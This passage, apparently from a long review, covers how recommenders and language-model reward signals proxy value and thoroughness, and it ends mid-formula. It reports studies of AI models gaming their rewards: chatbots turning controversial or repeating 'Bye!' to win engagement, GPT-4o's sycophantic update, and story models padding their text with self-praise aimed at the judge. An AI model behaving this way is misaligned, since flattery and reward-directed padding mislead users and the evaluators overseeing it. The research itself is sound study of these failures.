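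Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) reports that a survey-trained model for Facebook's short videos improved engagement, retention and satisfaction. According to PPC Land's *Meta shifts Facebook Reels beyond engagement metrics with new user survey model* (2026), Meta asks viewers, "How well does this video match your interests?" This is different from asking whether they enjoyed the video, since a football fan may find that a dull match report fits their interests perfectly.

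### Who answers

Surveying a random sample of users does not produce a random sample of answers, because some users are more likely to respond than others. Suppose a platform sends 1,000 surveys to keen users and 1,000 to casual ones. Of the keen users, 40 answer and 36 are satisfied. Of the casual users, 10 answer and 5 are satisfied. The raw satisfaction rate is 41 out of 50, or 82%, but the average of the two groups' rates, 90% and 50%, is 70%.

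*USM* (2024), which describes a survey model for reducing bad experiences in a feed, addresses this response bias with a second model that estimates how likely a user is to submit a survey. These estimates determine how much each answer counts in training. In the example, counting each casual user's answer four times would bring the total back to 70%. The adjustment works only if the casual users who answer resemble those who don't. If people mostly answer when something has annoyed them, weighting by group will not reveal that bias.

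### EASQ: learning from one answer in 10,000 views

Li, He and colleagues (2026) describe EASQ, a system they developed at Kuaishou, in *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation*. On about 0.5% of views, a small panel at the bottom of the screen shows the question "Are you satisfied with this video?" while the video plays, with the options satisfied, dissatisfied and uncertain. Viewers click on fewer than 2% of these panels, so the platform receives less than one answer per 10,000 views.

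If a single model learned from everything together, the huge number of watch times and likes would drown out these answers. EASQ therefore gives them a separate path through the ranking model:

1. The existing model turns information about the user and the video into an internal representation. A small set of additional parameters, using a technique called LoRA (low-rank adaptation), calculates an adjustment to it.
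2. A satisfaction branch uses the adjusted representation to predict survey answers. Its errors change the additional parameters but leave the existing model alone.
3. The main branch uses the same adjustment to predict which videos the user will prefer, judging by behaviour. Its errors change the existing model but not the adjustment.
4. A further training loss pushes the main branch to rank satisfying videos above unsatisfying ones.

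The satisfaction branch learns from pairs of videos, one with a better answer than the other. For each pair, it minimises

$$-\log \sigma(\hat{s}^{+} - \hat{s}^{-})$$

where $\hat{s}^{+}$ and $\hat{s}^{-}$ are its scores for the better and worse video, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns the difference into a probability. If both scores are equal, the loss is 0.69. If the better video scores 2 points higher, the loss falls to 0.13.

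The fourth step adapts direct preference optimisation, which trains language models on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. The method normally compares the model in training with a frozen earlier copy. EASQ replaces that copy with the satisfaction branch, which keeps changing as new survey answers arrive. The platform then ranks videos by the main branch's score, so the survey answers influence that score directly and the value function needs no separate survey term.

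Li and colleagues tested EASQ for seven days in two settings on the platform, using 5.1% of the main traffic.

| Measure | First setting | Second setting |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied answers | +0.93% | +0.53% |
| Dissatisfied answers | −0.65% | −1.13% |
| Watch time | +0.56% | +0.46% |
| Likes | +0.50% | +0.24% |
| Forwards | +2.18% | +2.05% |
| Seven-day retention measure | +0.042% | +0.043% |

These results are better evidence of value than the tests of duration corrections, which included no user surveys. They also show no short-term conflict between satisfaction and watch time. But EASQ trains on the same survey question used to measure satisfaction, so the satisfaction results are partly circular. Retention is a more independent check, and it rose very little. A week is also too short to reveal slow effects like those in Facebook's two-year holdout.

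The panel appears only after someone has watched for 7 seconds or reached the halfway point, so the platform never asks people who leave a long video immediately. It also asks during the video, so someone enjoying it at two in the morning can answer "satisfied" and regret the lost sleep the next day.

Li and colleagues checked whether the survey answers were meaningful by comparing them with viewers' behaviour. Satisfied viewers engaged with the video more than they usually did, and dissatisfied viewers engaged less. This suggests that people don't answer at random, but it provides little evidence about the videos for which a survey would be most useful, those that hold people's attention and leave them dissatisfied.

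### Anchoring value to one rare signal

A platform can also estimate value without a survey if it records some action whose meaning is reasonably clear. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2021), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, developed such a method for Twitter notifications that recommended tweets. They treat value as a hidden variable $V$, which is 1 if the user values the tweet and 0 otherwise. The goal is to rank by

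$$P(V=1 \mid \text{behaviours})$$

so that each behaviour counts only to the extent that it is evidence of value. To connect the hidden variable to the data, they need an anchor $A$, an action for which the designer already knows the probability of value. They chose the "See less often" button and assumed that nobody presses it on a tweet they value:

$$P(V=1 \mid A=1)=0$$

The anchor must also meet three conditions. First, its use must depend on value even after accounting for the user's other behaviours. Second, it must not cause those other behaviours, which is plausible for a button that people press last. Third, once someone has pressed it, the earlier actions that made a press more or less likely must provide no further information about value. Favourites would not be a reliable anchor for positive value, because people also used them to bookmark a tweet or end a conversation.

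A simplified example shows how one rare button can give meaning to the other signals. Suppose Twitter sends 10,000 notifications and users press "See less often" on 100 of them. The designer assumes in advance that users value half of all notifications. Every press must then fall among the 5,000 unvalued ones, which gives a press rate of 2% for unvalued notifications. If that rate is the same whatever else the user did, then for any behaviour $b$

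$$P(V=1 \mid b) = 1 - \frac{P(A=1 \mid b)}{P(A=1 \mid V=0)}$$

| What the user did | Notifications | Presses | Press rate | Share valued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All notifications | 10,000 | 100 | 1.0% | 50% |
| Clicked | 2,000 | 16 | 0.8% | 60% |
| Replied | 500 | 2 | 0.4% | 80% |
| Retweeted | 500 | 1 | 0.2% | 90% |

A retweet is strong evidence of value because people who retweet hardly ever press the button. The calculation also includes the many users who never press it.

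In practice, the press rate depends on other behaviour, because people often open a tweet before deciding that they want fewer like it. Suppose the press rate is 4% for unvalued tweets that the user has clicked. The 800 unvalued tweets among the 2,000 clicked ones then get 32 presses, and the simple formula gives a valued share of 20% instead of the true 60%. Milli and colleagues had this problem with the real data. When their model ignored the link between clicking and pressing, it gave a probability of value after a click of 0.32, below the starting assumption of 0.5. When they included the link, the estimate rose to 0.65.

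The full model also gave a probability of 0.77 for watching a video and 0.93 for replying, and it could account for combinations of behaviors. If someone opened a notification from their phone's home screen and then spent a long time on Twitter, the probability was 0.91. If they clicked on it while already using the app, it was only 0.64, since they might have stayed anyway. A simple weighted sum would give time spent the same weight in both cases.

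A weak point of the method is how it estimates the link between behaviour and value. Milli and colleagues compared notifications sent at random with notifications chosen by an algorithm, and assumed that users valued none of the random ones and half of the chosen ones. This attributes the whole difference in behaviour between the two sets to value. As they acknowledge, an algorithm trained to get clicks may get more of them for other reasons, so clicks could still influence the measure meant to replace them.

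They deliberately reported no engagement results, because a measure of value should differ from engagement. Instead, they checked whether the model ranked behaviours in a sensible order. This check can expose a badly specified model, as it did with the clicks, but it doesn't show that users would get more value from the new ranking. They suggest comparing the estimates with survey answers as a further test.

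### Quality scores and diverse audiences

Surveys and anchors rely on the judgement of the person watching, who may be happy with a false video. YouTube gives the example of viewers who are very satisfied with videos claiming that the Earth is flat. Bergen and Shaw describe a similar problem with Red Ice TV, a channel that critics accused of promoting white supremacy. Its five latest videos had over 30 times more likes than dislikes, because most of the people who watched them already agreed with the channel.

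Quality scores draw on other people's judgement. For news and information, YouTube pays evaluators to assess whether a video delivers what it promises, what expertise it requires and what reputation the speaker and channel have. Doctors help with health topics. A model trained on these assessments scores the remaining videos. YouTube promotes news videos with high scores and demotes "borderline" ones, which come close to breaking its rules.

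After YouTube began demoting borderline videos in 2019, US non-subscribers spent 70% less time watching them through recommendations. This confirms that the demotion worked as intended, but not that the evaluators and the model had picked the right videos.

A platform can also judge an item's quality by who engages with it. Suppose two posts get 100 likes each. The first gets 95 from one political side and 5 from the other, while the second gets 50 from each. The platform could score each post by multiplying its likes from the two sides and taking the square root, which gives about 22 for the first post and 50 for the second. A page owner who wants a high score then needs approval from people who usually disagree with each other, and more likes from loyal followers help much less.

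Cunningham and colleagues report two findings in favour of this approach. A Facebook study in 2020 found that comments with politically diverse engagement tended to be much higher quality. Twitter's Birdwatch, later called Community Notes, prioritised explanatory notes supported by people who otherwise disagreed. Its researchers found that users rated these notes more helpful and that the notes did more to correct false information.

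Broad approval is still an imperfect sign of quality, because a catchy false story about a celebrity may appeal to everyone and accurate advice about hunting licences may appeal mainly to one side.

Negative feedback can help too, even though few people give it. In 2022, Facebook used clicks on the "X" in the corner of a post to predict what people would dislike. When it added these predictions to the ranking, "worth your time" answers improved by 3.3% and viral inflammatory content fell by 8% to 10%.

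### Limits of survey answers

Survey models predict individual answers poorly. One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with the actual answers, so they explained about 4% of the variation. Such predictions can still be useful for choosing among many items. If predictions and answers follow a normal distribution, choosing the top tenth of items by prediction raises the average answer by 0.35 standard deviations, compared with 1.75 for perfect predictions. Several platforms also found that a model's accuracy varied between types of content, such as cats and politics.

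The predicted survey answer is itself a proxy, so ranking by it favours items whose answers the model overestimates. Testing the model on held-out answers collected under the old ranking may not reveal this, because those answers concern the items that the old ranking showed. The platform needs to keep surveying people after the change and to check the predictions for the highest-ranked items separately.

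Small differences in wording can change survey results. Workshop participants had found that users often gave significantly different answers when asked whether a post angered them and whether it would anger others. This gives a company some freedom to choose the question that supports what it already wants to do. Former Facebook employees have claimed that Facebook chose the question "Is this post good for the world?" because the answers correlated with its other measures of misinformation.

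Answers on five-point scales also tend to cluster at four and five, which is a problem for valued watchtime because it treats those ratings as a sign of value. If 95% of an excellent video's viewers and 90% of a mediocre video's viewers give at least four stars, valued watchtime will hardly differ from ordinary watch time. One remedy is to set a higher standard for the top rating. A 2018 YouTube survey offered one negative option, "not good", and four positive ones up to "absolutely outstanding".

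Viewers can also use surveys to campaign for or against a video. Bergen and Shaw report that fans of YouTube stars typically give glowing answers, and that other viewers have coordinated to submit negative ones. Random sampling makes such campaigns harder because viewers can't choose when the platform surveys them, but it helps little if most of a video's viewers belong to the campaign.

Improving people's survey answers about single items has not clearly improved their lives. According to Cunningham and colleagues, changes to ranking typically shift broad measures such as wellbeing and polarisation by less than 0.05 standard deviations after one to six months. In 2018, Facebook surveyed 100,000 people about a major ranking change and found no difference in wellbeing compared with a six-month holdout group. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.01 standard deviations, a platform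 would need about 157,000 answers in each group.

An average can also hide a larger effect on a small group, as when a 1% change overall comes from a 10% change for a tenth of users. Narrower goals are easier to test. One platform said it could reduce unwanted contact between strangers and teenagers, but that general wellbeing was very hard to improve.

### A sleep reminder that increased late-night use

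A correction also changes the data the recommender learns from. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, analyse a case from one of China's largest short-video platforms. In spring 2022, the platform asked 28 celebrities to record short videos telling viewers it was late and they should go to sleep. It randomly assigned 10% of its users to a treatment group. For this group, the ranking formula added a small bonus to the reminders between 1 and 5 a.m., until one appeared in each user's feed.

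The researchers compared 100,000 users from each group. About 18% of the treatment group received a reminder, compared with 2% of the control group. During the campaign week, the treatment group used the app 14.75% more late at night and 2.18% more overall. Late-night use was still 3.6% higher eight weeks after the campaign, although the bonus had ended.

Luo and colleagues think the campaign accidentally gave the recommender new data about users' tastes. Some users had been shown too little celebrity content for their reactions to indicate whether they liked it. The reminders prompted new reactions, which the recommender used to choose more appealing videos. Three results support this explanation. The treatment group's feeds shifted for weeks towards categories popular with celebrity fans, such as games and anime. Viewing of live streams, which the short-video recommender does not select,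 did not increase. App use also did not increase among people who never opened the app between 1 and 5 a.m.

This explanation fits the direction of the effect better than its size. The estimates imply that late-night use nearly doubled among people who saw a reminder because of the bonus, though they may have seen only a single clip of under 30 seconds. Yet the share of celebrity entertainment in the treatment group's recommendations rose only from about 2.03% to 2.06%. The researchers expected the largest shift among users who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content, but the differences between users with different levels of prior exposure were not statistically significant. The researchers also cannot fully rule out that the reminders worked as adverts and made people like the platform more.

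Survey terms could have a similar side effect. They promote items that the engagement models would have ranked lower, and those models then learn from how people react. A platform could measure this by adding a third group that sees the promoted items and excluding that group's reactions from the training data. The sleep-reminder experiment had no such group. It also did not measure sleep or wellbeing, so it cannot show whether the extra viewing left people worse off.

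## User reactions and length as stand-ins for thoroughness

A recommender's developers can survey people about existing items, but developers training a language model have to score millions of new texts that nobody has read. User reactions and answer length are both easy enough to collect at that scale, and developers have rewarded both, either deliberately or by accident.

### What makes an answer thorough

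An answer is thorough if it correctly covers what the question calls for, in the depth the reader needs. Suppose someone asks a chatbot, "How do I descale my kettle with vinegar?" Each of these two answers is 40 words long.

- **Answer A.** Half-fill the kettle with equal parts white vinegar and water. Boil it, unplug the kettle and wait an hour. Pour the liquid away, rinse well, then boil fresh water and discard it. Repeat the whole process if any scale remains.
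- **Answer B.** Limescale is a hard, chalky deposit, mostly calcium carbonate, that hard water leaves behind when heated. It can build up in any kettle over time. Vinegar is a popular remedy because its acid dissolves the deposit, leaving your kettle clean.

Only Answer A is thorough, because a thorough answer has to be complete, detailed and correct. Answer B is accurate and in some ways more detailed, since it names the main mineral in limescale, but it gives no instructions. "Add vinegar, boil, wait, rinse" mentions every main step but gives no quantities or times. If Answer A gave the waiting time as one minute instead of an hour, it would be just as complete and detailed, but most of the scale would probably still be there.

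An answer's thoroughness also depends on the question, unlike its word count. If the user had asked what limescale is and why vinegar removes it, Answer B would be the thorough one and Answer A would be padding, text that adds length without adding relevant, correct and new content.

Immediate user reactions are a limited measure of thoroughness because the person who asked often cannot judge well whether an answer is complete. Someone who has never descaled a kettle, for example, may not notice that an answer leaves out the rinsing step until the tea tastes of vinegar.

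### Chatbots rewarded for keeping people talking

The clearest experiments with engagement rewards for text come from chatbots meant for companionship or entertainment. Users of the Chai app talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023), Irvine, Boubert and colleagues had the chatbot write four candidate replies to each message and used a reward model to choose which to send. They trained the reward model on the app's logs to predict what the user would do next. The chatbot did not change, so this was closer to ranking than to reinforcement learning.

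The study compared chatbots using three versions of the reward model with a chatbot that used none, testing each on a separate group of new users for 30 days.

| Behaviour the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Rate of requests for a new reply | Retention at day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user continues the conversation | **+23.6%** | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
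| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | **+30.3%** |

The chatbot version that increased conversation length the most had the smallest gain in retention. Each retention figure has a margin of about 4.5 percentage points, so the difference is probably real. One likely reason is that users who request a different reply are complaining about a specific message, while a conversation can end for reasons unrelated to the replies, such as the user having to catch a train. Conversation length also depends on things other than the text, since conversations became 3% shorter when the researchers delayed the chatbot's replies by one second.

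Engagement and retention may suit a company that wants to entertain people, but they don't show whether a reply was correct or complete.

Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, examined how such rewards change the replies. They trained classifiers on 3.1 million messages from BlenderBot, a public chatbot, to predict how a user will respond. For each test conversation, they generated 20 candidate replies and kept the one with the best predicted response. Crowdworkers compared these replies with the original chatbot's, and a language model labelled the behaviour shown in each reply.

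| Response the system aimed for | Comparisons won minus lost | Controversial | Unfriendly | Asks for information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original chatbot) | – | 17.0% | 9.0% | 32.5% |
| Any reply | −1.0% | **24.5%** | **12.5%** | 47.5% |
| A reply of at least 20 words | **+12.0%** | 17.0% | **12.5%** | 46.0% |
| A joyful reply of at least 5 words | +9.5% | 8.5% | 6.0% | **49.0%** |

Optimizing the chatbot to get any reply from users made it more controversial without making people like it more. Pang and colleagues suggest that controversial messages may provoke users into answering, and note that a user's long reply can be a tirade. Optimizing for joyful replies halved the share of controversial messages, but a chatbot that avoids controversy may also avoid serious subjects users want to discuss.

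Optimising for some reactions can reward a model for ending the conversation instead. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes language models optimised to earn "love" reactions, which users tend to give as they finish a conversation. The share of messages containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2% with moderate optimisation and 2.8% with aggressive optimisation. Both models asked about half as many follow-up questions as before, and in some conversations the more heavily optimised one kept replying "Bye!" to successive messages.

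### Thumbs-up data and the GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. Three days later, it began to withdraw the update because the model had become sycophantic, flattering users, validating their doubts and encouraging impulsive actions. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

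OpenAI published a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May. According to OpenAI, the update had combined several changes that looked beneficial individually, including a new reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Adding a term to a recommender's value function can similarly reduce the relative influence of the others. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not report how much the thumbs reward or any other change had contributed to the sycophancy.

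OpenAI launched the update even though some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. Offline evaluations generally looked good, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like the new version, but none of the evaluations tracked sycophancy.

OpenAI's metrics for A/B tests include thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, so the test partly checked the update against the same kind of signal that OpenAI had just started to reward. A test of thoroughness would have the same weakness if readers' approval served as both the reward and the check, because readers may prefer an answer that leaves out an awkward qualification.

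### Reading time

Reading time is the closest textual equivalent of watch time, but no well-known study appears to have used it as a reward for training a model to write long text. In related work, *Time Matters* (2024) uses the time readers spend on MSN articles, but only to recommend existing articles.

*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) uses the time a person takes to choose between two answers. It assumes that people decide faster when they have a stronger preference. Let $d$ be the difference in value between the answers, $t$ the time taken and $c$ the choice, coded as $+\tfrac12$ for one answer and $-\tfrac12$ for the other. In this model,

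$$d = \frac{E[c]}{E[t]}$$

so timing adds information about how strong a preference is. But this measures how hard the decision was, not how long the person spent reading.

Evidence from search engines and videos gives good reason to be wary of rewarding reading time. Dissatisfied visitors stayed longer on difficult web pages than on easy ones, and the rambling kettle guide got more watch time than the clear one. A language model rewarded for reading time could learn to give rambling answers to every question. At 240 words a minute, every 240 words of padding would add a minute of reading time for anyone who kept going.

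### How a small preference for length grows

Developers can also reward length without meaning to. Length bias is the tendency of a judge or reward model to score longer text higher when the extra length adds nothing of value. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, trace it to the human raters whose judgements train reward models. Raters find complex answers hard to evaluate, and long answers look thorough to them. A reward model trained on their ratings then learns to associate length with approval.

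Training turns this into a much larger effect. Developers usually penalise a model for moving too far from its original behaviour. With such a penalty, the best possible policy gives answer $y$ to question $x$ with probability

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{R(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model, $R$ is the reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the original model is equally likely to write a concise answer and a padded one, and the padded answer earns 0.1 more reward. In a standard reward model, a gap of 0.1 means that raters would prefer the padded answer 52.5% of the time, which is hardly a preference at all. But with $\beta = 0.1$, the trained model writes the padded answer 73% of the time, and with $\beta = 0.02$, it does so more than 99% of the time.

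Real training runs don't reach this optimum exactly, but they move toward it. Wang and colleagues cite work by Singhal and others in which responses grew longer during training and length accounted for much of the apparent improvement from standard methods. They also cite a study in which reward models that score each step of reasoning gave higher scores to longer steps, even when the logic was unchanged.

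### Longer stories that praise themselves

In *Writing-Zero*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) report figures for creative writing from two versions of the same base model, Qwen3-32B-Base. They trained one with a conventional reward model that gives each text a single score. They trained the other, called Writing-Zero, with a model that compares two texts, writes a critique based on criteria for that task and then scores both. The table also includes a model they fine-tuned on examples. They don't state the unit of length.

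| Model | Mean length of response | Mean length of redundant explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional reward model | 1,872 | 417 |
| Writing-Zero | 1,292 | 58 |
| Fine-tuned on examples | 1,251 | 125 |

In the redundant explanations, the model justifies or praises its own work, for instance by explaining how well a story meets the user's request. If the response lengths include these passages, they account for 359 units of the 580-unit difference in length between the first two models. This padding is aimed at the judge, since a reader who wanted a story has no use for it.

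The conventional reward model was part of the set-up that produced more padding, even though it agreed with human preferences more often on held-out pairs of creative texts (64.7% of the time, compared with 57.5% for the reward model behind Writing-Zero). Developers who choose a reward model for its accuracy on such pairs may therefore still get padded text. The comparison does not show that the reward model alone caused the difference in padding, because the two versions also used different training algorithms.

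Benchmarks can also miss the damage. The model trained with the conventional reward scored 8.87 on WritingBench, a public benchmark, even though some of its responses degenerated into gibberish during training. Writing-Zero scored 8.29. Writing-Zero did better on the researchers' own test, scoring 3.84 to the other model's 2.83, and they say this test agrees well with human judgement.

### Removing a length direction

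Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tried to remove length bias from reward models that were already trained. Such a model converts a text into a long list of numbers, its activation, and calculates the reward from that. The method looks for a direction in these numbers that corresponds to verbosity:

1. Collect correct answers to school maths problems and have a language model rewrite each one more verbosely.
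2. Average the activations of the verbose answers and of the concise ones, subtract one average from the other, and scale the difference to length 1. Call this direction $p$.
3. For any new text with activation $h$, subtract the part that lies along $p$ before calculating the reward:

$$h' = h - (p^\top h)\,p$$

With only two numbers, an activation of (3, 4) and a length direction of (1, 0) would leave (0, 4).

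The researchers then checked how often each reward model preferred a correct answer to an incorrect one. The concise correct answers averaged 171 words, the verbose correct ones 477 and the incorrect ones 184. A model without length bias should do equally well with both kinds of correct answer. All five reward models showed a bias, but not all in the same direction. An older one, based on the language model DeBERTa, was no better than chance with concise answers but often chose the verbose correct ones. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length, penalised verbose answers and sometimes preferred a short incorrect answer to a verbose correct one.

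Removing the direction narrowed the gap in both cases. The next table shows results from other tests.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between reward and length, DeBERTa model | 0.61 | 0.07 |
| Correlation between reward and length, Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| Average accuracy of the five models on RewardBench 2 | 70.1% | 69.3% |
| Accuracy when the reward model picks one of 64 maths answers | 62.1% | 62.8% |

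The researchers wanted Skywork's correlation to rise, even though this moved it further from zero, because the model had been penalising verbose correct answers. Good answers may well be longer on average, in which case a fair judge's scores would correlate with length too. The loss on RewardBench 2, a general test of reward models, was small and stayed below the researchers' limit of 5 percentage points, though that limit was rather lenient.

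They also had each of the five reward models choose the best of 64 answers to general questions. With four of the models, the chosen answers did better against a baseline after adjustment for length. The method did not help the fifth, and *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026), a related paper by an overlapping team, counts that result as a decline.

The verbose maths answers contain the same solution as the concise ones, so the direction mostly captures extra words. An answer that is longer because it covers more is a different case. Fein and colleagues acknowledge that trade-offs between length and correctness are harder to measure in open-ended writing.

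### Length-controlled win rates

An older correction adjusts the results of comparisons and leaves the judge alone. AlpacaEval is a benchmark in which a language model compares a chatbot's answers with those of a baseline chatbot. In 2024, Dubois and others added a length-controlled win rate to it, based on a logistic regression. In simplified notation, the probability that chatbot $m$ beats baseline $b$ on question $x$ is

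$$P(m \text{ wins on } x) = \sigma\!\left(\theta_m + \phi_m \tanh\!\left(\frac{\ell_m(x)-\ell_b(x)}{s}\right) + \psi_m \gamma_x\right)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\theta_m$ is the chatbot's general advantage, and $\ell_m(x)$ and $\ell_b(x)$ are the lengths of the two answers. The standard deviation of the length differences is $s$, and $\phi_m$ measures how much the length difference affects the result. The last term accounts for the question's difficulty, $\gamma_x$, which matters more for some chatbots than for others. Because $\tanh$ levels off, an answer ten times too long gains little more than one five times too long.

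After fitting the equation, the analyst sets the length term to zero and averages over all questions:

$$\text{length-controlled win rate} = 100 \times \operatorname{mean}_x\, \sigma(\theta_m + \psi_m\gamma_x)$$

Leaving difficulty aside, suppose $\theta_m$ is −0.2 and $\phi_m$ is 1. If the chatbot's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, the chatbot has a 64% chance of winning. At equal length, its chance is 45%, so the chatbot is slightly worse than the baseline and seemed better only because its answer was longer.

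Length-controlled win rates closely resemble the corrections for video length, because both stop extra length from automatically earning credit. A percentile within a duration group compares a view with other views of similarly long videos, and a length-controlled win rate estimates how often a chatbot would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

### Why text length is not like video duration

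Despite the resemblance, a video's duration is fixed before the recommender ranks it, whereas a language model determines the length of its answer as it writes. The recommender can select a longer video but can't lengthen one, so duration acts as a confounder. For a language model, one reason to write more is that there is more to cover.

Length therefore has two roles in text. If one chatbot habitually writes more than another, its answers may score higher for reasons unrelated to coverage, and the analyst should remove that advantage, as with duration. But when a model adds the missing rinse to its kettle instructions, the extra words are how the answer becomes more thorough. Statisticians call such a variable a mediator, and adjusting for it removes part of the effect the analyst wants to measure.

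The table compares three answers to a question that calls for ten points of information, each taking 30 words to state. The judge gives 0.2 for each point covered and, because of length bias, another 1 for every 100 words. The last three columns show the scores after subtracting different penalties per 100 words.

| Answer | Points covered | Words | Judge's score | Penalty 1 | Penalty 1.67 | Penalty 2 |
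|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 4 | 120 | 2.0 | 0.8 | **0** | **−0.4** |
| Thorough | 10 | 300 | **5.0** | **2.0** | **0** | −1.0 |
| Padded | 4 | 300 | 3.8 | 0.8 | −1.2 | −2.2 |

Without a penalty, the thorough answer scores highest, but padding a short answer nearly doubles its score. A penalty of 1 exactly cancels the judge's bias, so padding gains nothing and the thorough answer still scores highest. With a penalty of 1.67, the thorough answer scores no higher than the short one. With a penalty of 2, it scores lower, so a model trained with that penalty would learn to leave things out.

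The penalty of 1.67 is what an analyst might get from ordinary data. Write the judge's score as $S = aT + bL$, where $T$ is the number of points covered and $L$ is the length. A regression of the score on length alone does not give the bias $b$ but

$$b + a\,\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(T,L)}{\operatorname{Var}(L)}$$

The second term is real thoroughness that comes with length. If nobody in the data pads, all variation in length reflects coverage, and this term reaches its maximum of 0.2 for every 30 words, or 0.67 for every 100. In that case, a correction that makes the correlation between score and length zero removes all the credit for thoroughness. AlpacaEval's regression is more elaborate, but if a chatbot wins more often on the questions where its longer answers cover more, those wins can still be counted as an effect of length.

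Comparing texts with the same content but different lengths avoids this problem, because $T$ doesn't vary. The concise and verbose maths answers that Fein and colleagues used come close to this.

Even a perfectly chosen penalty works only if the judge can recognise coverage. If the judge in the example scored length alone, the thorough and padded answers would tie under every penalty. Lamparth and colleagues similarly distinguish corrections that are merely too strong, which a smaller penalty can repair, from those that remove a feature carrying real information about quality, which it generally cannot.

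YouTube creators also shortened or lengthened their videos when the metric changed, so duration is fixed for one ranking decision but can change over several months. A text generator can make the same kind of adjustment within a single training run.

### What happens when only length is corrected

Lamparth and colleagues tested a simple length penalty in reinforcement learning. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, with the reward

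$$\tilde R(x,y) = R_{\text{RM}}(x,y) - \lambda\,\frac{n_{\text{tok}}}{100}$$

where $R_{\text{RM}}$ is the reward model's score and $n_{\text{tok}}$ is the length in tokens, the words and word fragments that language models process. They ran the training four times at each of three penalty strengths, with $\lambda$ set to 0, 4 and 8.

| Result | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Mean length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
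| Confidence the model states in its answers | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a right answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 72% | 65% |
| Accuracy on trivia questions with free-text answers | **56%** | 41% |

The penalty shortened the answers, as intended, but the model became more confident and less accurate on trivia questions. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor trivia accuracy, so the penalty caused the change. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions stayed the same, so a developer who tested only those would have seen no loss of knowledge.

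The researchers call this reward bias substitution, in which correcting one bias redirects optimisation towards another feature that the reward model also scores highly. Hedging is probably the link here. A phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure" adds words, and reward models tend to score it lower. Fein and colleagues found that accuracy in picking the correct answer dropped by an average of 22.6% when that answer expressed uncertainty. Under a length penalty, removing a hedge therefore both reduces the penalty and avoids the lower score for uncertainty.

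These results come from one small model and one reward model. Accuracy may also have fallen because the shorter answers contained less of the working that helps a model reach the right answer, which would be no better for a developer who wants thoroughness.

Agreement with the user is also tied to length. Lamparth and colleagues studied 14,375 responses from eight language models to Reddit posts. Other users had judged each poster to be at fault. Responses that sided with the poster were about 125 characters shorter on average, after controlling for the model and the post. Telling people they are wrong probably takes some explaining, so a penalty on length could encourage sycophancy. In the training experiment, however, sycophancy did not change significantly.

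Developers can easily miss such side effects because they usually test a corrected reward model on a fixed set of texts. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score calculated from such a set can reliably distinguish a successful correction from one that moves the bias elsewhere or goes too far, even if the true quality of every text is known. They construct four cases that share the same reward model, correction and test texts but start training from different language models. The test scores are identical, yet the trained models turn out differently.

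One published method for calibrating rewards reduced the average strength of the correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04 across all answers in a test set. But when Lamparth and colleagues compared answers to the same question, they found that after calibration, all four of the newer reward models favoured shorter answers on AlpacaEval, and three had a stronger length bias than before. On maths problems, the calibrated models favoured longer answers. Training compares possible answers to the same question, so the pooled figure was falsely reassuring.

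The researchers also reviewed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference training. In five, true quality fell in at least one setting. Another 12 reported an improvement in the texts that the corrected reward produced or selected, but did not track enough other features to rule out a new bias. The other 13 did not measure the quality of such texts.

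## Checklists and claim counts as measures of thoroughness

Penalising length stops padding from raising the reward only if the reward also depends on coverage. Developers can score coverage more directly by counting the correct claims in a text, or by having a judge check the text against a list of things it should contain. Counting claims works for any question without preparation, but it doesn't reveal what an answer has left out. A checklist can reveal omissions, but someone has to write one for each question, and it includes only what they thought of.

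### A reward for correct claims

VeriScore, a widely used fact-checking tool for long text, first uses a language model to split the text into claims small enough to check separately. It then uses a search engine to find evidence on each claim and a language model to classify whether the evidence supports it. If the text contains $T$ claims and the evidence supports $F$ of them, the text's precision is $F/T$.

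Precision doesn't measure coverage. An answer consisting of one correct claim has perfect precision, and it is much easier to write than one with fifty. Recall is the share of relevant facts that the answer includes, but nobody has a full list of those facts. VeriScore estimates recall as $F/K$, where $K$ is the median number of claims in answers to similar questions. That median depends on whose answers it includes. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) found that using a different pool of models could shift the combined score for precision and recall by more than 0.1 for identical answers.

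Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, consider $K$ too arbitrary and use the number of supported claims itself. Their reward for an answer $y$ is

$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu\,\mathbb{1}(y \succ y_{\text{ref}})$$

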